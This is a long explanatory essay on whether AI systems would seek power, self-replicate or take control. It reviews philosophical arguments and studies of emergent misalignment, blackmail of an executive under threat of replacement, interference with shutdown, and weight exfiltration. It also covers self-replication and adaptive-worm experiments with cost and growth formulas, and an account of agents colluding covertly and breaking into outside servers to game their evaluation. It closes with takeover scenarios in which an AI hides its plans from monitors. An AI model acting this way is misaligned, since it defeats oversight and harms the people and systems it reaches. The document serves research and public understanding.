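An AI with a modest goal would have much less reason to fight for power than one with an ambitious goal, though power would be useful to both. Bostrom also imagined an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. He pointed out that it might still gather resources without limit to keep checking that there really were 32, as long as checking had no downside. But rebellion is risky, and if the AI is already 99.9999 per cent sure of its 32 paperclips and would lose them if it failed, rebelling makes sense only if it is even surer of winning.

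### Would most goals lead to a grab for power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and because he would probably fail. Bostrom's second premise is about what would be useful to an agent, but a prediction of catastrophe needs a premise about what the agent would do.

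Gallow tests that premise by assuming orthogonality and picking an agent's desires at random. Each possible future gets a score for how well it satisfies the agent, and no future is more likely than another to score well. If the agent faces a single choice between any two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if the actions are killing everyone and learning to dance the Macarena.

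He did find three biases. The agent leans towards actions with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires (in many cases), and towards actions that leave it more choices later. For example, suppose someone offers it ten prizes, one after another, and taking a prize ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the first one only a tenth of the time.

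Gallow doubts that these biases amount to a drive for survival or power. In one of his examples, an agent can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face further choices if it survives. The bias towards more choices makes it likely to play roulette. He also stresses that a real bias can be tiny. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round ones, but anyone who bets that a person will pick 500,000,000 will almost certainly lose. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some grains of truth but is "mostly false".

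The result about single choices is less damaging to Bostrom's argument than it sounds, because the argument is about gaining a better position now and using it later, which takes at least two steps. Gallow is less definite about longer plans. When a reader proposed a more realistic model, Gallow replied that there are more plans that begin by seeking power, which favours seeking it, but that these plans are also less predictable, which counts against seeking it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

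Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to show that there is some truth in the claim that they would. He defined power as the range of outcomes, and of chances of outcomes, that an agent could bring about, and proved that on several versions of this definition an agent with random goals tends to prefer having more power. However, he also proved that many situations cannot be ranked by how much power they give an agent. For example, an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable would want the power to block a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes worthless would want the power to secure a few successes, and neither power is simply greater than the other.

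The exception is near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about the one it most prefers. An agent with nearly any goal therefore has reason to seek such power if it would have to give up little enough to get it. Tarsney thinks this means the argument has the most predictive value for an AI with a good chance of total control, and rather little for one with strong rivals. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

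Both philosophers assume almost complete ignorance of the agent's goals, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out about Gallow's result. But developers will not choose an AI's goals at random. They train it for particular work, which could make it safer than a random agent or, if the work rewards amassing money or territory, more dangerous. Gallow has shown that catastrophe does not follow from logic alone. How likely it is depends on what training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the view that an AI has reason to resist human control, concedes to Gallow the related point that an argument giving only the direction of a motive, and not its strength, identifies an incentive but does not predict what the AI will do.

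### Wanting power and wanting all of it

Most people want money, but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this comparison to argue that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence. The AI must want power so badly, or care so little about everything else, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

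Developers sometimes train AI systems to pursue the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a simulated gardener that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system meant to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's upper edge, so it tipped the block on end. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts all these cases but considers them far too mild, and mostly too dependent on very simple systems, to support a forecast of disaster.

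The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got a refusal on the grounds that the model's aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. This weakens Russell's example. When he and others first worried about such instructions, it seemed that programmers would have to write an AI's goal as a formula, which would leave things out. A modern model takes instructions in ordinary language and infers most of what the speaker meant.

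But the reply shows only that the model can recognise the right answer. Bostrom's first premise is that an agent may fully understand what people value and still aim at something else. A model's answer about a hypothetical case in a chat is also weak evidence of what it will do with real tools over hundreds of steps.

### Do AI systems have goals at all?

Gallow sets aside an even more basic doubt about whether an intelligent machine needs to want anything. Most technology does its job without wanting anything, and he asks why an intelligent machine could not play chess or direct air traffic in the same way. Human Progress applies this doubt to HAL, arguing that evolution gave animals a will to survive, but a properly designed AI has conditional goals that people control from outside, so it need not develop ambitions of its own.

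Chatbots seem to support this view. The same model will argue for a policy and then against it, depending on who is asking, which is unlike an agent that ruthlessly pursues one goal. Omohundro expected a system able to modify itself to remove such inconsistencies until it had one consistent set of preferences, because they waste resources and let others exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that never meets anyone inclined to exploit it may lose very little by being inconsistent. Tarsney is sceptical too, although his proofs assume a consistent agent.

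Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require it to. If they are right, an AI could accept new goals from its developers without being irrational.

The usual answer is that agents are commercially useful. Tarsney agrees that an intelligent system does not have to be an agent, but thinks people will choose to build agents because a system that can carry out a long plan can replace expensive labour. Companies already sell AI agents for programming and office work. Such an agent can be dangerous if it keeps one objective for the length of a task and a person or rule stands in the way, even if it has no lifelong ambition. Still, the objection has some force against stories in which an AI schemes for decades. That would require goals that survive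 across many conversations and several rounds of retraining, and the argument from convergence does not explain where those goals would come from.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this way of talking is a mistake. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but gradually and under human control. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) quotes their complaint that utopian and dystopian writers alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In response to the paperclip story, they argue that businesses try out a new system on minor jobs before they trust it with major ones, and that a machine that took its orders so literally would fail at the minor ones.

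That argument works fairly well against a stupid paperclip machine, but less well against Bostrom's, which understands exactly what its owners want and passes every trial until it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on controls that work even if the AI's goals are bad, such as limits on what it can access and people who check its work. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that such controls are enough. The group also rejects labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority.

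Another critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be right. The disagreement is largely about whether trials on small jobs would expose a bad goal. They would if the system behaved the same way during a trial as afterwards, and there is now some evidence on whether systems do.

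### Malice by accident

Bostrom warned against expecting human passions in a machine. He was thinking of a mind built from scratch, but today's language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of spite. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little extra training can bring out malice in a model.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of the study's publication in *Nature*, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. They called the effect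 emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect did not appear in the controls, which used either secure code or insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore did not cause it. The harm seems to come from examples in which an assistant slips a flaw into code for someone who has not asked for one.

The 20 per cent figure is probably too high as a general measure. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 models with public weights. Only two, both very large, showed it consistently. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a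 sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it answered that it would "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described making the person beg for their life and then shooting them.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became hostile. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the hostility and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. That is encouraging for companies that fine-tune models, but when the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the two large models behaved about as badly after the shortened training as after the full training.

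*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same kind of problem with three other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training, training on good behaviour afterwards, and adding a request for the bad behaviour to the bad examples. The treated models could pass ordinary tests but then give hostile answers when a prompt resembled the original bad data. The effect is also inconsistent in other ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to fix the models immediately, but much of the improvement depended on the length of the answers in the training data.

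Researchers disagree about why this happens. One popular explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters, and the training makes a villain the default. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The retrained model's answers tended to be more evil when the question was closer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Changing only the format of the training examples, from advice to code or the reverse, cut the effect by about half, a larger drop than one would expect if the model had become a villain in all contexts.

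If Li and colleagues are right, the models' hostility is inconsistent and falls far short of that of Ellison's computer, but it is still a reason not to dismiss malice entirely. The hostile answers serve no further goal, so instrumental convergence cannot explain them, and nobody trained the models to give them. However, these experiments mostly measured the models' written answers to questions, and writing a threat is much easier than producing a plan that works.

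### Malice on purpose

Somebody could also build a hostile AI deliberately. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) offered general guidelines for doing so and said they knew of no earlier work on designing a malevolent machine. They defended publishing the guidelines by comparing their work to computer security, where researchers publish methods of attack so that others can prepare defences. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can repair a bad intention the way a software company can usually repair a published flaw within weeks.

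*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) notes that many kinds of people, with varying competence, might try to create a malevolent AI, and that they could corrupt an existing system instead of building a new one. In March 2016, for example, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours.

In April 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a modified copy of a free program called Auto-GPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other AI agents. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent's only effect on the world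 had been two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

People often tell the story of ChaosGPT as a joke, and GPT-3.5 was indeed hopeless at the job, but it did not refuse. ChaosGPT was an obedient AI with a malicious user. It failed because it lacked the ability, so its failure is a poor guide to what a much stronger model would do with the same instructions.

### What models do when nobody asks for harm

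If training an AI to reach goals makes it seek power, the effect should appear as training proceeds. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for it in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small public model whose developers had released copies saved at many points in its training. They focused on the stage in which the model was rewarded for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They gave each copy the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another AI model judged whether the answers showed power-seeking reasoning.

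Before that stage, the rate was 25 per cent after one kind of preparatory training and 38 per cent after the next. It reached 46 per cent early in the reward training, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. This does not fit the simple idea that more goal-directed training means more power-seeking. But the training rewarded solving short problems, in which power is of little use. The judging was also uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak.

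Tests with simulated tools produced more alarming behaviour. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In one scenario the model handled a company's email and learned from it that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Although nobody had suggested blackmail, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried it in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In other experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes despite instructions to allow it.

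Critics call such tests contrived. The Anthropic researchers had closed off milder options and placed the affair where the model could hardly miss it, so the model may have chosen blackmail simply because it was the obvious way to continue the story. The researchers said they knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared this field to the 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiasts read too much into striking anecdotes and neglected proper controls.

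The objection is fair as applied to the percentages, which come from one invented office and are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real one. But artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55 per cent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stated that it was being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that trials on small jobs will reveal a bad system, but such trials may miss one that behaves better under test. Nor does the objection apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into a real company's systems in July 2026, apparently to find out how their own evaluation was scored.

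## Could an AI spread itself across the world's computers?

When the OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, the models making their decisions still ran on hardware that OpenAI could switch off. The break-in was therefore not autonomous replication, which requires a working copy of the model to run on a machine outside the developer's control.

Much simpler programs have spread this way for decades. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next over a network. Morris apparently meant no damage, but the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they could do little else. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though this was little better than a guess. The worm could run on only two families of computer, and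 within days programmers at several universities had worked out how to stop it.

Later worms spread faster. In January 2003, infections by a worm called Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes it had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. Its growth stopped because only about 75,000 machines were vulnerable. Slammer was 376 bytes long, the length of a short paragraph. Even a fairly small AI model is more than a hundred million times bigger.

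### What has to be copied

A working AI agent has four parts. The weights are the trained model. The inference software loads the weights into memory and runs them. The harness turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command, and feeds the results back to the model. The fourth part is the instructions, which may fit on a page. Everything except the weights is small or freely available, so most of the practical difficulty of spreading an agent comes from the weights.

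If a model has *P* parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each parameter takes up *B* bytes, and the connection carries *R* bits a second, then the time to send the weights is

t = 8PB / R

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 54-gigabyte file. Sending it over a good office connection, at one gigabit a second, takes a little over seven minutes. Uploading it from a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take six hours.

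The table compares that model with two larger ones. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with the model in the middle row at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Model | Size of file | Time at 1 gigabit a second | 80-gigabyte processors needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1 |
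| 122 billion parameters, about 1 byte each | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 25 |

The last column matters more than the transfer time. AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the whole file has to fit in the processors' memory, with some space left for the work in progress. A single data-centre GPU can hold the smallest model in the table. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 of them with fast connections between them, and 25 gaming computers in 25 houses would be a very poor substitute. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. The trillion-parameter model still takes 500 gigabytes.

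Copies of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, can also download those weights from a public website. In a few of Palisade's runs, the agents did this without the researchers suggesting it. A model like Claude or GPT would first have to get its weights past its developer's security.

### Paying the rent

A copy also needs a computer to run on for as long as it lasts. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents form a population that nobody controls. Air and colleagues summarise these agents as acquiring resources and evading shutdown. The agents might get their start through stolen weights, a careless user or an escape. They would then need money, honestly earned or not, to rent computers for more copies, and would have to spread those copies widely enough that no single shutdown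 could stop them all.

Rent limits such a population in a simple way. If the copies together earn *Y* dollars a year and each costs *c* dollars a year to run, their number cannot stay above

N = Y / c

Air and colleagues put the rent of one suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. At $1.50 an hour, an income of $100 million a year would pay for about 7,600 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model. At the higher prices they give for newer GPUs, the same income would pay for fewer than 200 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Each copy can run many agents at once, so there could be considerably more agents than copies.

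In a fictional scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November, with 70 per cent of them devoted to making money. The scenario allows for a point of "saturation", after which further growth becomes difficult. At Palisade's prices for the smaller models, 100,000 copies would have cost between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion a year in rent. By the end of November 2026, there was no public sign of them.

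Copies of an AI that run on hijacked computers avoid the cost of renting servers, but the owners bought those computers for other purposes and may notice that they have slowed down.

### From copying to breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first well-known experiments. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) found that agents built on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, and that more intelligent models tended to be better at it. According to Air and colleagues, one model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

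The task was less alarming than the titles. The agents already had access to the machine they were copying themselves to, so they did not need to break in, earn money or hide. Copying files and starting a program is ordinary work for a system administrator. The experiments did show that fairly small public models could do that work without help.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* instead separately tests four abilities that a replicating agent would need: obtaining its weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and remaining on them. Its 20 families of tasks include simulated versions of services such as payment processors. The best model had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

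The scoring was lenient, because each model had ten attempts and needed only one success. A model that succeeded on 7 per cent of independent attempts would have about an even chance of passing. Models handled the websites of computer-rental companies well, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They always failed a check that required a matching photograph and identity document, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

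RepliBench left open whether an agent could complete all the steps in a single run. In May 2026 Air and colleagues reported that agents had broken into a server, installed a working model there and, in some trials, had the new copy do the same to another server. The researchers gave each agent a single prompt telling it which machine to break into and what to install, with no further help. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

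| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
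| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

Claude's 81 per cent comes from 29 successes in 36 runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent. Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight models from Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the larger of the two Qwen models instead.

Most of the improvement was in getting copies to run rather than in hacking. GPT-5 gained full control of the target in 96 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, but never got a copy working. Opus 4.5 gained control every time and got a copy working in 16 per cent of runs. The researchers had made the servers easy to break into, and the harder part was moving a very large file and getting unreliable software to start. Opus 4.6 was much better at that. The same skill makes a model more useful to paying customers,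 so developers are unlikely to hold it back.

To test whether copies could copy themselves in turn, the researchers set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first, and it spread through the other three, each with a different weakness to find, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In repeated laboratory trials with the larger Qwen model, leaving out refusals, 19 per cent of attempts succeeded at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one complete chain in a thousand if every copy had only one try, but a real agent could try again.

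The targets were also unrealistically easy to attack. Each had a single, simple flaw and no defensive software, and held login details that a real web application would rarely expose. Each also had enough GPU memory to run the model, and the agent knew each target's name in advance. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding powerful, reachable and weakly protected servers, but they did not test this.

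### A worm that adapts

Computer viruses have always copied themselves without any intelligence, as sceptics of the Fudan experiments pointed out, but viruses and worms usually carry a fixed set of attacks and can't spread further once people have repaired the few flaws they exploit. The WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, although a fix for the flaw it used had been available for months.

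*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm without that limitation. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built it around an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. On each new machine, the worm looked for weaknesses and generated an attack to exploit them. If it captured a computer with a GPU, it installed another copy of the model there. Captured devices without a GPU, such as cameras, ran a lighter program that sent queries to a machine with the model. A worm of this kind can therefore occupy computers far too weak to run an AI model, but they become much less useful to it if the machines with GPUs go offline.

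The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average it gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and used those flaws to break into machines.

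Guan and colleagues say the worm took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. Going from one machine to sixteen or seventeen in five days means a doubling time of about 30 hours, roughly 12,000 times as long as Slammer's. The researchers expect faster hardware to speed up the spread.

The network was favourable to the worm because every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case, and even basic internal barriers would have held the worm back substantially. However, the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the study stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed, which seems right.

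### Who wants the copies?

All these experiments measured whether agents could spread when researchers told them to or built them to do so. They did not test whether a model would try to spread unasked.

There is less evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves. Air and colleagues review several studies in which models tried to copy their weights, usually after the researchers had given them a reason. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it then had an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate while managing a group of computers under pressure. But the AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations,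 even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

A model with no inclination to spread might still do so if a person told it to. The anonymous user who told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity could give the same order to a model capable of spreading. Refusals are weak protection. The Qwen models refused often but inconsistently, depending on how the researchers described the task, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals automating known methods than about an AI going out of control on its own. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a security expert named O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet released malware that carried its own language model.

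The two biggest American developers now give replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. These changes are harder to defend because models do better on replication tests than they did in 2025.

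### Defended networks

Palisade's servers were easy targets. The AI Security Institute tests models against harder ones, in simulated company networks, and the results changed quickly during 2026. According to the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's small, weakly defended network in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, which follows many recommended security practices and, unlike the earlier networks, has no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five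 hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11, at a cost of $429 and a time of 42.6 hours.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An intruder who can work unnoticed for 15 hours has a considerable advantage. Some targets are still beyond these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

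Still, the result makes it much less reassuring that Palisade's servers were easy to break into. Breaking in is no longer clearly the hard part for the best models. The main obstacles to their spread are that their weights are secret and very large. Open-weight models trailed the leaders in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025. The AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the newest advances. If they do keep pace, anyone will be able to download a model with abilities similar to Astra's during 2027.

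### What happened in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best evidence of what agents do on real networks. OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

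Many of the agents were working on problems that could not be solved. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. None of this raised the agents' scores.

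METR's account is limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and could not question the main model involved. Even so, the agents showed several of the abilities on RepliBench's list, including getting access to outside computers.

The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of their runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack lost its main coordinators and activity fell sharply. Agents that had copied their weights onto machines they controlled would have continued the attack.

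The timing is less reassuring, given that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's experiments. The first message of this kind dates from 12 May, during training, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the activity later that month. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran code there, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July.

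### Where the growth would flatten

Palisade also built a simulator to show how fast copies might multiply. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation. Palisade's paper describes the simulator but does not give that figure. The 13,000 figure implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes, which fits the measured copying times, but it assumes an unlimited supply of targets, much as Drexler's formula assumed unlimited food.

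For a self-copying AI, the feedstock is computers that are powerful enough, reachable and badly defended. Air and colleagues say that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, but they do not estimate the number. As an invented example, suppose that ten million machines in the world could run a 27-billion-parameter model and that one in a thousand is both reachable and easy to break into. That leaves 10,000 targets. As the copies use these up, more of their attempts land on machines they already hold, and a standard formula for such growth is

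N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

where *K* is the number of targets, *t* is the time in hours, and *r* is the initial growth rate, here 0.79 an hour.

| Time after release | Copies with unlimited targets | Copies with 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 114 | 113 |
| 12 hours | 13,000 | 5,700 |
| 18 hours | 1.5 million | 9,900 |
| 24 hours | 169 million | 10,000 |

If one machine in a hundred were vulnerable instead, the copies would level off at 100,000, only about three hours later. A wrong guess about the number of targets therefore has little effect on the timing, as with Freitas's figure for the world's biomass, but it greatly changes the final number of copies.

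The growth might also never start. Suppose each copy makes *a* attempts a day and survives for *d* days before the owner removes it. If a fraction *f* of its attempts are on suitable machines, and a fraction *s* of those succeed, each copy produces on average

M = a × d × f × s

new copies, and the population shrinks if *M* is below one. Take one attempt an hour, a one-in-three success rate like Qwen3.6-27B's, and ten days before discovery, the median for companies that Air and colleagues cite. Then *M* is 80*f*, and the copies multiply only if at least one attempt in 80 is on a suitable machine. If owners noticed within a day, it would have to be one in eight. These figures are rough, because an agent could probably dismiss an unsuitable machine in much less than an hour, while a real target would usually be harder than Palisade's.

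An AI's supply of computers can be replenished, unlike a forest eaten by grey goo. If an owner wipes an infected computer and switches it back on without repairing the flaw, the AI can infect it again. People also keep adding to the supply by buying more GPUs.

In the popular scenario, an AI is both extremely capable and present almost everywhere, but for now those two requirements conflict. A model that needs 25 linked GPUs can run in few places, and one that fits on a gaming computer is much weaker. This protection may not last long. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs a single GPU, succeeded in a third of its attempts, about a year after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which had succeeded in 6 per cent.

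## Could a rogue AI take control or kill everyone?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not gain power over anyone. An AI that controlled ten thousand computers could steal and disrupt a great deal, but people would still run armies, courts and power stations. To hold power, an AI would need people or machines to carry out its orders even when someone objected.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The July break-in is arguably a small example, but an AI takeover would be a far bigger event.

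An AI might take control without first spreading to other computers. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the AI that plans to take over never tries to leave its developer's data centre. It gains more by staying, because the company keeps giving it more responsibility.

Writers on the subject describe three ways most people could lose control of their future. An AI might seize power, people might gradually hand power to AI, or a few people might use AI to take power from everyone else.

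### A sudden takeover

The best-known case for a sudden takeover is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anybody uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider losing control of such an AI the default outcome.

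*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates its argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which starts by working on a large set of mathematics problems and ends up taking over the world. A global pandemic strikes in several waves along the way. Sable has to make long-term plans, hide them from its developer and get people to help it without understanding why. The people in the story make this easier by training a very capable system that they cannot understand and then putting it to work.

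The YouTube channel AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable several abilities that current models lack but might plausibly gain within a few years. One is reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, which would make a secret plan easier to hide because developers now look for signs of trouble by reading what a model writes as it works.

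Sceptics complain that a story is not evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that Sable's story takes up one of the book's three parts and that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. The complaint is fair for a book whose title promises certainty. A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not how often such sequences would fail partway.

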